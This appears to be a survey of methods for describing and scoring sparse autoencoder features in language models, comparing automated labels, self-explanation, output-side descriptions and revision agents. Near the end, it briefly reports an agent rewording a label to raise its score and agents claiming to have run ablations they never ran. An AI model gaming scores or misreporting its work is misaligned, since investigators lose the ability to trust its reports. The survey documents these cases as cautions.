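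Average scores were much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. The intraclass correlation is also low when features have similar true scores, which may explain some of these values. In either case, a single detection score per feature is weak evidence that one feature has a better label than another. Averaging over several draws would help, and this is practical because detection takes little compute.

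The SAE's design explained less of the variation than the pipeline's settings did, in both models and for every score. If two papers report different average scores for different SAEs, the difference may therefore come from their pipelines.

### One label for many features

An accurate label may not identify a feature, because it may fit other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. Knowing a feature's label would still leave the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates.

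The most common label, "plural nouns", described 101 features across 18 layers. According to the researchers' notes, some of these features were active mainly in algebra or scientific writing, while others predicted words such as "are" and "were".

Detection can't reveal this, because it tests one feature at a time. Two features with the same label and the same active passages will get the same score, however high it is. McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which compares a feature with its closest neighbours:

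1. Find the features most often active on the same text, for example the top eight.
2. For each neighbour, collect pairs of passages. The first passage activates only the feature, and the second activates only the neighbour.
3. Have the judge estimate, from the label, how likely the feature is to be active on each passage.
4. Count how often the first passage gets the higher estimate.

If "plural nouns" fits both features, the judge can only guess, so the score is about 0.5. McCann estimates that using eight neighbours, with four pairs for each, takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. The paper describes the method but doesn't test it.

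The 82.1% figure probably overstates the problem for a typical SAE, because the sample covers a narrow subject and its labels average only three words. Nearly all of the most common labels concern singular and plural words. McCann expects machine-written labels to be repeated across features even more often but didn't measure this. Longer labels would rarely match word for word, but they can still be too general to tell two features apart. Exact matches do occur, since Pepper and colleagues found the same label, about completing a code snippet, on an event-handling feature and 50 others.

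A label shared by 101 features may be good enough for finding passages about plural nouns, but someone who wants to switch off one particular feature needs to know which of the 101 it is.

### Experts against automated labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne audited Delphi's labels and found that 38% failed their criteria. They built an agent to write better ones. The agent could test sentences it wrote, examine weaker activations and steer the feature. They then compared its labels for 27 features with Delphi's and with labels from human interpretability researchers, who used Neuronpedia's testing and steering tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and served as the judge.

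| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary reports 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The 58% is the experts' detection score alone, while the other two figures are averages over all three scores. The experts' average over all three is 67.6%, which puts them about 16 points behind Delphi, not 26.

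Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves may limit how well any label can score. If a feature is active on several unrelated things, or its weak activations have no clear pattern, no short label will predict its activations well. Consistent with this, the best score per feature fell as activation spread over more tokens, from an average of 91.6% when a single token accounted for at least half of a feature's total activation to 76.7% when no token accounted for as much as a tenth.

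The other explanation is that the judge scores careful labels too low. One expert label covered "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and "to" in "to date". It scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The expert's label includes Delphi's phrase, so a judge that applied it correctly should have accepted almost all of the same passages. The extra phrases are too rare to explain a difference of nearly 40 points.

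A limit in the features can't explain that result, because it would apply to every label for the feature, and Delphi's label had already scored 97.5%. It also doesn't explain why Delphi and the agent had similar averages, since a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both. As the researchers revised its instructions, the agent began to write labels like Delphi's because those scored well, which may be why the averages were similar. In one run it rephrased a label 45 times without investigating further, and gained two percentage points.

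Detection was also the wrong test for some expert labels. The label for the feature in the audit that predicts a next token related to applications scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. An intervention test would have been fairer to the expert. Another expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5%, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that it was accurate in manual tests, but the label is so abstract that the judge and the expert could both be partly at fault.

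Several experiments on the same 27 features would help to separate the explanations:

- People could act as the judge. If the expert labels then scored much higher, the original judge was the problem.
- The researchers could shorten each expert label to its main claim and score it again. A large gain would show that the qualifications had confused the judge.
- They could add inactive passages that nearly fit the labels. Correct qualifications should help on these passages, even if they don't help on random ones.
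- They could measure how easily a judge can recognise the feature's active passages without any label. If that is hard too, the feature itself is probably the limit.

### Scoring without a label

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes a test of the last kind. A judge reads five passages and has to find the intruder. Four of the passages activate the feature, while the intruder activates only other features. The active tokens are highlighted in the four passages, and a similar number of random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

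The two researchers tried the task themselves on 105 features from a small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall, and 78% of the time with the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83 and were usually a little lower, so a language model can do most of the scoring. Because the two researchers also designed the test, the human scoring is worth repeating with other readers.

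Paulo and Belrose also used the task to compare strong and weak activations of the same feature. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and the intruder came from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. When four came from the weakest and the intruder came from the strongest, it was right only about 13% of the time. Weak activations therefore often look different from strong ones, but they have too little in common with each other for a strong one to stand out.

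Without a label, the explainer's mistakes and wording can't affect the result, but some problems with detection remain. The intruder is rarely a near miss, so if the other four passages are about dogs, a judge could find it just by noticing that they are all about animals. The "papers" feature from the untrained model would also be easy to recognise. The test can't be used to choose between two labels, and it is most useful alongside a detection score. If a judge can easily find the intruder but every label scores badly, the feature has a recognisable pattern, and the problem must be in the labels or the way they are scored.

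## What direct comparisons have found

The two main comparisons each cover only some of the methods. In 2024, Kharlapenko and colleagues compared automated labels with self-explanation, which injects a feature into the model and asks the model to describe it. In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared automated labels with descriptions of a feature's output effects, and left injection for future work. Neither group tested both injection and output-effect descriptions on the same features.

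### Self-explanation against automated labels

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested self-explanation on half of the features in a layer-6 SAE for Gemma 2B. They generated 32 self-explanations of each feature at different scales and discarded features with low maximum self-similarity, where the method had probably failed. Llama 70B then judged whether the self-explanations agreed with each feature's Neuronpedia label. The agreement rate was about 51% when Llama was given all 32 self-explanations and about 54% when it was given only the top three by composite score.

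The second figure should be lower than the first, because the 32 definitions include the top three. The other 29, many of them wrong, may have made the judge less likely to notice a correct one.

The researchers then examined 100 random features for which the judge had found that all 32 definitions disagreed with the label. They sorted these features twice, once using a standard that was more lenient toward self-explanations in cases like "compile", where the definition gives the broader meaning and the label gives the word.

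| Verdict on the 100 disagreements | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both correct, but the correct self-explanation was outside the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Only the self-explanation correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the label correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Feature too hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

The judge was often wrong about these features. Both descriptions were correct for 35 of them under the lenient standard and 39 under the strict one, so the true rate of agreement was probably closer to 70% than to 51%. Nobody checked whether the judge had made the opposite mistake on the features where it found agreement.

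Under the lenient standard, 68 self-explanations were correct, compared with 44 labels. Under the strict standard, the counts were 59 and 60. Judging self-explanations more strictly accounts for their drop, but it shouldn't have made another 16 labels correct. The researchers seem to have also changed their view of what some features represent. A label that names only the word "compile" is incomplete if the feature represents a concept, but exactly right if it represents the word. The lenient counts therefore probably underrate the labels.

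Even the strict result is biased towards self-explanation, because the method was compared with weak labels from GPT-3.5 and the features it was most likely to fail on had already been removed. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that the weak labels made the comparison unfair, and they don't claim that researchers should prefer their method. They conclude only that the two methods make different errors, so it may be worth reading both explanations.

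A reader of the post asked how the researchers knew which descriptions were correct. The researchers replied that they had judged this themselves, using examples from different activation levels, and that their judgement could be very inaccurate. The reader had seen features that appeared to detect a particular word but were active on only some of its occurrences, sometimes with no clear pattern to which ones. Activating passages don't show the occurrences where a feature is inactive, so predicting activations on new text would have been a better test. The researchers had an automatic pipeline for this, but found it too slow to run on several explanations per feature.

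In later tests of this kind, the labels usually scored higher than untrained injection. They scored about 7 points higher in the simulator test by Li and colleagues, and 2 to 14 points higher when Pepper and colleagues measured how often texts written from each description activated the feature.

### What a second method adds

These later averages don't show how often one method is right where the other is wrong. The 2024 counts do, and they allow a rough estimate of what a researcher gains by using both. Suppose that both methods are correct whenever they agree. The share of features that a method describes correctly is then

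0.51 + 0.49 × (share of the disagreements in which it is correct).

With the strict counts, this gives 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.60 = 80% for the labels. At least one description was correct for 80 of the 100 disagreements, which gives 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.80 = 90%.

| Correct description from | Strict counts | Lenient counts |
|---|---|---|
| The label | 80% | 73% |
| Any of the 32 self-explanations | 80% | 84% |
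| At least one method | 90% | 89% |

Each method fails on 20% of features, and both fail on 10%, so the second method correctly explains about half of the features that the first gets wrong. If their errors were independent, both would fail on only 4%, so some features are probably hard for any method.

The 90% figure is optimistic, most obviously because some self-explanations that agree with the weak labels must be wrong. Both could easily contain the same mistake, such as giving the meaning of a word when the feature detects its spelling. If a tenth of the agreements were wrong, every figure in the table would fall by about five percentage points.

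The comparison also leaves out features with low self-similarity, and Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report how many they discarded. If they discarded a fifth of all features, and self-explanation was right about none of those, its success rate would fall from 80% to 64%. The share of features that at least one method explains correctly would fall only to 88%, since the labels would still be right about most of the discarded features.

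Counting all 32 self-explanations is generous too, because a researcher has to choose among them. With only the top three, the strict figure for self-explanation falls to about 75%. With 32 attempts, one may also match the feature by luck. Injecting random directions, or comparing each set of definitions with another feature's examples, would have shown how often that happens.

The largest problem is that the researcher doesn't know which method to believe. Under the strict standard, exactly one method was correct in 41 of the 100 disagreements, and these cases made up 20% of all features. A researcher who picked a description at random in these cases would be right half the time and get 80% of all features correct, no better than with one method alone. The researcher can gain the extra ten points only by running a further test to find out which description is right.

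### Labels against output-side descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues worked on a larger scale and scored every description automatically. They sampled 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1-8B and 2,560 neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama, along with features from GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions from three kinds of evidence: activating text, vocabulary projection and token change. For activating text on the SAE features, they used Neuronpedia's labels. Labels they generated themselves for 1,080 features scored about the same.

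Each description went through two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge read three sets of texts from the model being studied, one generated with the target feature amplified and the other two with a random feature amplified. The description passed if the judge could use it to pick out the target feature's texts, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

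Each cell in the table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. The 95% margins of error are between 1 and 3 points.

| Evidence | Gemma, residual stream | Gemma, MLP | Llama, residual stream | Llama neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.6, 49.2 | 50.4, 35.1 | 30.3, 71.8 | 85.6, 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1, 56.5 | 20.9, 37.2 | 18.2, 64.2 | 71.2, 45.8 |
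| Token change | 44.7, 54.9 | 22.3, 40.3 | 21.4, 72.0 | 74.0, 43.8 |
| Activating text and projection | 66.9, 52.0 | 56.6, 38.6 | 36.9, 68.9 | 86.7, 40.7 |
| Activating text and token change | 67.0, 61.9 | 56.4, 46.2 | 37.2, 68.0 | 87.2, 41.7 |
| Projection and token change | 53.1, 63.0 | 24.3, 46.6 | 20.9, 67.4 | 72.4, 44.3 |
| All three, in one prompt | 66.6, 64.9 | 55.7, 48.7 | 36.0, 71.2 | 86.2, 41.8 |
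| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7, 66.9 | 31.6, 49.9 | 28.5, 75.4 | 84.9, 44.6 |

Among the single methods, activating text did best on the input test in all four groups, and in three further groups from Llama and GPT-2. Results on the output test were more mixed than Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest when they summarize the output-side methods as winning across all models and feature types. Vocabulary projection beat activating text in only four of the seven groups, and lost clearly on Llama's residual stream. Token change beat activating text in six groups, but by just 0.2 points on Llama's residual stream.

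The input percentages are hard to compare between columns. If a description has nothing to do with an SAE feature, the feature will usually be inactive on all ten sentences, and the resulting tie counts as a failure. A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so one average will almost always be higher than the other, and even a useless description could pass about half the time. This probably explains much of the difference between the neurons and the SAE features. The test also contains no near misses, so it is lenient towards descriptions that are too broad.

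Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the two output-side methods together can often replace activating text with much less computation. On the input test, the pair came within 3.5 points of activating text for Gemma's residual stream, but the gap was 26 points for its MLP features. A researcher who wants to know when an MLP feature is active therefore still needs the activating text.

Human ratings broadly supported the automatic results. Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features. They preferred descriptions based on activating text for inputs, those based on projection for outputs, and those combining all three methods for both. Projection's advantage on outputs was smaller than expected. In a separate check, the judge model was better than people at matching steered text to descriptions, so the students may have missed subtle effects. The students also rated the input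 side using the same passages that the activating-text descriptions were based on, which favoured that method.

### One prompt or three joined descriptions

The last two rows of the table show two ways of combining the same evidence. In the raw ensemble, the explainer receives the activating passages and both token lists in one prompt and writes a single description. In the concatenated ensemble, the explainer describes each kind of evidence separately, and a program joins the three descriptions. The researchers also had a language model summarise the three descriptions, but the summaries scored worse than either ensemble.

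The raw ensemble did better on inputs, while the concatenated ensemble did better on outputs. The input gap was largest for Gemma's MLP features, where the raw ensemble scored 55.7% and the concatenated one 31.6%. The output gap was at most about four points in these groups, so the raw ensemble is the safer choice for most purposes.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that description length matters, because a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include an activating word. But three joined descriptions should usually be longer than one. A simpler explanation is that two of the three joined descriptions concern the output, and the sentence writer has no instruction to ignore them when writing sentences meant to activate the feature. The raw ensemble's description keeps input and output apart because its prompt calls for both what triggers the feature and what the feature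 then does. This would also explain why joining the descriptions hurt results so much for MLP features, whose output-side descriptions were poor guides to the input.

The reason the raw ensemble beat activating text on the input test is less clear. The promoted tokens may help the explainer choose between several patterns that fit the passages, but the results for GPT-2's MLP features cast some doubt on this. Descriptions from projection alone passed the input test for only 6.3% of those features, yet adding the projected tokens to the activating text raised the pass rate from 39.7% to 51.2%. The ensemble also used a different prompt, which asked for one or two sentences, so some of the gain may have come from the wording or from a longer answer. A good control would be to give the explainer another feature's token list, because if the pass rate still rose, the feature's own tokens would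 not be the reason.

Adding evidence didn't always help. For Llama neurons, projection alone had the highest output score. The best result on inputs for these neurons, 89.8%, came from a method that used only activating text but generated several descriptions and kept the one with the best simulation score.

### An agent that revises both descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not revise their descriptions. Liu and colleagues built an agent that writes separate descriptions of the input and the output, tests both and revises whichever fails, for up to ten rounds. It also writes a third description that connects the two.

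Its output score rises when a description covers promoted tokens and falls when it covers suppressed ones. Suppose that amplifying a feature raises the logits of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the total increase of 6, so it scores 5 / 6 = 0.83. "Adjectives" covers the same 5 but also "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1.5) / 6 = 0.58.

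On 100 Gemma-2-2B features, the agent's output score averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for token change. On the input score, which also tests near misses, the agent scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. SAGE scored lower mostly because near misses activated the feature.

The agent's advantage over token change comes mainly from revising its descriptions. Across a larger set of 250 features, its first descriptions scored 32.5% on output, not far above token change, and its final ones scored 69.5%. The agent revises against the same score used in the comparison, so some of the gain may come from fitting the test. A second judge model, which did not see the first one's scores, agreed with 87.1% of its pass-or-fail decisions on output descriptions. A quirk of one judge is therefore less likely to explain the gain, but both judges applied the same rules to the same evidence.

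Token change also measures a feature's effects on random text, while the output score measures them in passages that activate the feature. This puts token change at a disadvantage, although passages that activate the feature better reflect what it does in normal use. The agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature, compared with fewer than 5,000 for token change. That is too many for a whole dictionary, but it may be reasonable for a few important features.

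### How often the input and output descriptions match

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared pairs of descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma SAE features, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream. In each pair, one description came from activating text and the other from vocabulary projection. They considered descriptions that had passed their tests.

| Relation | Share | Example: activating text, then projection |
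|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling such as horror and drama; much the same genres |
| Compositional | 23% | Political events and milestones; days, weeks and months |
| More abstract | 23% | Bird species and wildlife; birdwatching and ornithology |
| Unrelated | 13% | Notable places and organisations; self-reflection and purpose |

In a compositional pair, the two descriptions cover different aspects of the feature and make more sense together. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the researchers' blog post about the study, explains that the feature in the table activates on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes "week", "day" and "year". It may therefore help the model write phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day".

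In the third category, the projected tokens represent a broader concept than the activating text. The bird example shows that these categories depend heavily on judgement, since birdwatching isn't obviously broader than bird species and another reader could have called the pair similar. The unrelated example may partly reflect a poor summary, since the description from token change for the same feature mentioned the word "general", which is not closely related to self-reflection.

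The 2026 analysis by Liu and colleagues sorts pairs into three categories. A pair is Equivalent if both sides express the same core concept, Shift if they express different concepts with a supported connection, and Break if both descriptions are well supported but the connection between them isn't. The two sides differed for 70.7% of features, which were classed as either Shift or Break. Shift was by far the largest category.

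A language model did the sorting and the researchers reviewed it, but the model's instructions probably made Shift more common. The model had to rule out Break first, then choose Equivalent only if the core meaning was the same, not just broadly related in topic, and otherwise choose Shift. The model also received the agent's third description, which the agent had written to connect the two sides, and this would have made Break harder to justify. One Shift feature activates on the word "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". The agent explained this by saying that isolation evokes strong negative feelings, but a reader who saw only the two lists might have called it a Break.

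Two of the researchers independently sorted a sample of 40 features and chose the same category for 70% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.58. For 92.5% of the features, they agreed on whether the proposed connection was plausible. The boundaries between the categories are uncertain, so the 70.7% figure is less precise than its decimal place suggests.

The categories behind this figure and those in the 2025 study don't match closely enough for a comparison to show that careful testing reveals more differences. In the 2025 study, 59% of pairs were not "similar", but that figure falls to 36% if a more abstract description counts as the same core concept.

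The studies also used different evidence for the output side. The 2025 study used vocabulary projection, while Liu and colleagues changed the feature in passages that activated it and measured the logits. They report that in early layers, the projected tokens often resemble the tokens that activate the feature. Projection would then repeat the input description, making the input and output descriptions look similar even if the feature's real effect was different. Half of the features in the 2025 study also came from MLP layers, while all of those in the 2026 study came from the residual stream.

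The descriptions were not equally precise. A 2025 input description passed if it did better than unrelated sentences. For a 2026 one to pass, the feature had to activate on at least 80% of prompts that fit the description and stay inactive on at least 80% of near misses. Narrower descriptions of the two sides are less likely to look alike. A fair comparison would need the same people to sort both sets of descriptions, for the same features, into one set of categories.

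### Whether knowing both sides helps with steering

Differences between descriptions matter most when choosing features for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scored features in two Gemma-2 models on how well they represent their input and how well they affect the output. Features rarely scored high on both, and high input scores tended to appear in different layers from high output scores. One feature activated strongly on tokens like "_primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Steering with it had no meaningful effect until the strength was so high that the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary".

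This is consistent with the finding that 215 of 250 features had reliable descriptions on both sides, because a feature can raise the logits of a recognisable group of tokens by too little to change what the model writes.

The 2025 study reports that choosing features by output score made steering two to three times better. Liu and colleagues tried the same filter on 500 pairs of concepts and features in Gemma-2-2B, and it did slightly worse than no filter. A filter based on their agent's descriptions and scores did 23.2% better than no filter, averaged across the different numbers of pairs kept. Their test used a smaller model, a different judge and different rules for choosing the steering strength, so they don't think it disproves the earlier result. The descriptions of both sides were more useful than the output score in this test, but it covered only one layer of one model.

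### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When two methods disagree, the cause can be the feature itself or a fault in one of the methods. A common case is a feature that shows no effect when steered. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered features over a wide range of strengths and found that some did not respond at any of them. In one 9-billion-parameter model, the share that did not respond was 2.7% in layer 20 and 46% in layer 36. A researcher who steered late-layer features at a single moderate strength could easily conclude that many of them do nothing.

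The same caution applies to labels. *SAEExplainer* examines the feature description "third-person singular verbs", which sounds like a normal grammatical feature, but the paper considers it a plausible mistake by the labelling model. If another method disagreed with the description, a researcher would have a reason to check it. The table lists the most common patterns of disagreement and a test for each.

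| Pattern | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The label names one word, but the self-explanation gives a broader concept | The feature is weakly active on related words; or it detects only the word, and the prompt drew out the word's meaning | Measure the feature's activation on synonyms, then run the repeat prompt |
| Self-explanations describe unrelated things, such as gifts and charm | The feature detects a spelling; or the scale is too low and the definitions are arbitrary | Run the repeat prompt, and test words that share the letters but not the meaning |
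| The self-explanation resembles none of the other evidence | The injection failed; or the activating examples missed a second meaning | Write texts to fit each description and count how many activate the feature; inject a random direction as a control |
| The activating text and the projected tokens suggest different concepts | The feature really links two concepts; later layers change its effect; or the explainer summarised the tokens badly | Read the token list itself, then amplify the feature in activating passages and see whether the same tokens rise |
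| Vocabulary projection and token change suggest different effects | Later layers change the effect; or the clamped value is too high for random text | Repeat token change in activating passages, at strengths that the feature reaches naturally |
| The label predicts activation well, but steering doesn't produce the concept | The steering is too weak; or the feature tracks the concept without making the model write about it | Raise the strength until the output changes by a set amount, and compare a random direction of the same length; also switch the feature off in activating passages |
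| Steered text has a clear theme, but activating text has none | The feature is easier to describe by its output; it has several unrelated inputs; or the corpus lacks the right text | Sort the passages into groups, check whether a judge can find an intruder, and scan a different corpus |
| The label fits the strongest passages, but new texts written to fit it don't activate the feature | The label is too broad; a more specific feature has absorbed part of this one; or the new texts lack context | Lengthen the texts, try narrower versions of the label, and check which other features are active on the failures |

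## Combining the methods in an investigation

Running every test on every feature would take too many resources, and most of the results would go unused. For example, someone searching for passages about tourism doesn't need to know what amplifying the tourism feature does. It makes more sense to run the less demanding methods on the whole dictionary and save the more demanding ones for a few features. The procedure below draws on several studies, none of which tested the whole sequence.

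### The procedure

1. Fix the purpose, and write down what would count as success before looking at any features.
2. Run the cheap methods over every feature. These provide an automated label, a list of tokens from vocabulary projection and the feature's density.
3. Make a shortlist from the labels, the token lists and the features' activations on relevant text.
4. Gather whichever kind of evidence is missing. A feature that has only a label needs an output test, and one found by steering needs activating text. For a dead feature, start with projection and injection, then try to activate it.
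5. Try to break the label with text that nearly fits it. If two methods disagree, the table at the end of the previous section suggests which test to run.
6. Record what activates the feature and what it does to the output as two claims, each with its own confidence.

A simple scale is enough for the last step. Confidence is low if the claim fits only the evidence used to write it, medium if it has also predicted new evidence, and high if it has passed tests against near misses and a suitable control, such as steering with a random direction.

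The purpose determines which method should lead and when the work is finished.

| Purpose | Leading method | Main check | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: finding text about a concept | Activating examples and automated labels | Near misses, and fitting text on which the feature is inactive | Precision and recall on new text are good enough for the search |
| Steering: changing what the model writes | Steering at several strengths | A random direction of the same length, and whether the text stays coherent | The intended change appears in coherent text, and the control doesn't produce it |
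| Circuit analysis: tracing how parts of a model produce a particular output | Switching features off in the relevant passages | Reworded passages, and switching off several features together | Switching off more features barely changes the output |
| Audit: looking for unwanted behaviour | Prompting the model, with features as a source of ideas | Whether the behaviour appears in ordinary answers | A prompt reliably produces the behaviour, or the budget runs out |

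For the fifth step, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent has a tool that can run tests with four kinds of text: text that should activate the feature, text that should not, pairs that differ only in the supposed trigger, and text designed to prove the current label wrong. They found this the most useful of the agent's tools. In one case, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate a feature. The word alone was not enough, because the feature was about recorded evidence.

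### Making the shortlist

The simplest way to make a shortlist is to search the labels for relevant words, but this misses any feature with a wrong or incomplete label. Searching the lists of promoted tokens as well would find some of the missed features.

A second approach searches for features by their activity, without relying on labels. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's FeatureFinder tool measures every feature on groups of prompts, such as Spanish text and text in other languages, and uses a statistical test to find features that tend to be more active in one group. With 16,384 features and the usual 5% threshold, about 820 would pass by chance even if none of them responded to Spanish. FeatureFinder therefore corrects for the number of tests and requires the difference to be large. A judge model then screens the remaining candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4.0% of them.

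The prompts need careful matching. If all the Spanish prompts are recipes and the others are news reports, the shortlist will contain features for food.

### A budget for 16,384 features

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. The table shows the total at those prices for an SAE with 16,384 features, a common size for Gemma-2-2B, alongside Paulo and colleagues' estimates for automated labels and detection scores.

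| Work | Cost per feature | All 16,384 features | Shortlist of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated label | $0.0002 | $3 | $0.01 |
| Detection score | $0.006 | $96 | $0.29 |
| Agent | $0.39 to $1.70 | $6,400 to $27,900 | $20 to $85 |

Labelling and scoring the whole dictionary, then running the agent on 50 features, would cost about $120 to $185, less than 2% of the cost of running the agent on every feature. The prices come from different models and pipelines, so only the rough proportions matter.

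The table also leaves out people's time. If someone spends ten minutes checking each of the agent's reports, 50 reports take about a day and 16,384 take more than a year of full-time work. Even if agents become much cheaper, investigators will still need a shortlist wherever a person has to check the results.

A small shortlist leaves many poor labels in place. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are easier to explain by their effect on the output. That would be roughly 2,500 features in a dictionary of this size, but the estimate comes from seven features in a sample of 50, so the real number could plausibly be between 1,100 and 4,300. Detection scores won't find these features, but comparing each label with the tokens the feature promotes can flag them, and the projection that finds those tokens takes almost no compute.

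### Feature 11, step by step

Feature 11 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B is one of the seven. The labels and scores below come from Parkhamchuk and Payne's study. The steps marked as illustrative are invented to show how the procedure would continue.

For example, a researcher might want a feature that makes the model more likely to mention applications. This is a steering task, so the feature's effect on the model's output matters most.

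Delphi's label for this feature described input patterns and scored 85.5% on detection, so a researcher who shortlisted only low-scoring features would have skipped it.

In an illustrative case, a feature's projected tokens include "application", "applicant" and "apply", but its label mentions none of them. The researcher shortlists the feature because of this mismatch.

The human experts concluded that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications. Their label scored only 55% on detection, probably because the feature is often active before any word about applications appears. As an illustration, a better test would be to amplify the feature in passages where it is active and see whether the logits of words about applications rise, then switch it off and see whether they fall. As a control, the researcher would also steer with a random direction of the same length.

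Breaking the label (illustrative). The feature might anticipate applications, or it might just detect words that often come before "application", such as "job". Comparing "job application" with "job interview" wouldn't help. The model processes text from left to right, so the activation on "job" can't depend on the word that follows. The researcher has to change the earlier words instead:

- "Please complete the attached job" makes "application" a likely next word.
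- "He was late for his job" makes "interview" more likely.

If the feature is active on "job" in both cases, it probably detects the word. If it is active only in the first case, the experts' description is better. The researcher also needs to find out whether "application" means a request, a piece of software or a use, as in "industrial applications of graphene".

Record. Before any of the illustrative tests, the two claims would look like this:

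| Side | Claim | Support | Confidence | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The feature is active on the patterns in Delphi's label | 85.5% on detection | Medium | Near misses, including the two "job" sentences |
| Output | The feature makes words related to applications more likely to come next | The experts' judgement | Low | Amplifying it and switching it off in activating passages, with a random direction as a control |

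The investigation isn't finished for this purpose, even though the feature has a high-scoring label. Someone who only wanted to find similar passages could reasonably stop here.

### When to stop revising

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent stops when the same label has ranked first for consecutive rounds, its average rank has improved by less than half a place, and new negative examples have revealed no further errors. If two labels with different meanings are equally well supported, the agent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic. It did this for a feature with one leading label about code and equations and another about medical research.

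Revising a label for too long can make it worse. In several runs, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent found a correct explanation partway through, kept revising and finished with a poorer one. Its runs could reach 350,000 tokens, and it tended to neglect early findings in favour of recent ones. Results improved when the agent could save observations and retrieve them before writing the final label. Keeping every version of the label with its test results is also worthwhile, because the investigator can then restore the best one.

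A useful rule is to stop after a round that produces no new evidence, even if the score rose, because an agent can raise its score by rewording a label. The investigator should also check that the agent ran the tests it reports. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, which remove parts of a model and measure the effect, when their code showed they hadn't.

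### DAFI, an agent for both sides of a feature

DAFI, the agent built by Liu and colleagues, automates much of the fourth and fifth steps. It writes an input hypothesis, an output hypothesis and a functional hypothesis that connects the two. To pass, the input hypothesis must meet the 80% thresholds for fitting prompts and near misses, the output hypothesis must score at least 0.5 out of 1, and the functional hypothesis must be rated at least 4 out of 5 by a judge model.

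DAFI first runs nine steps that produce and score all three hypotheses. If a hypothesis fails, the agent chooses a repair based on the type of failure. It may narrow an input hypothesis if matching text doesn't reliably activate the feature, or add exclusions if the hypothesis also fits near misses. For a poor output hypothesis, it can examine more tokens or steer the feature in different passages. It then reruns only the affected steps, for up to ten rounds, and returns the version with the best results.

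DAFI's first explanation of one layer-18 feature failed all three tests because it conflated the idea of adding with words about supplements. After five rounds, the input hypothesis covered words for adding in several languages and excluded "extra" and "supplementary". The revised explanation scored 1.00 on input, 0.93 on output and 5 on function.

Across 250 features, the share that passed all three tests rose from 8% to 80%. Most features (145) took no more than two rounds of revision, and only eight reached the limit of ten. Besides comparing DAFI with SAGE and token change, Liu and colleagues tested it against Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that received the same pipeline and basic instructions.

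| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Functional score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | – | 796,000 |
| Token change | 100 | – | 27.8% | – | 4,840 |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 758,000 |

Without a budget limit, Claude Code passed all three tests for 19 of its 25 features, or 76%, close to DAFI's 80%. It used nearly 18 times as many tokens as DAFI, so DAFI's main advantage over it is efficiency. With a limit, Claude Code passed all three for only two features, but that comparison is less informative because the limit only prevented it from starting another round, and a first round could use far more than DAFI's entire budget. Its 8% pass rate matches that of DAFI's unrevised hypotheses.

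DAFI also saves notes on successful repairs and uses them on later features. With notes from 120 features, its pass rate on 50 others rose from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Notes from Gemma reduced token use on a Qwen model by 14.5%.

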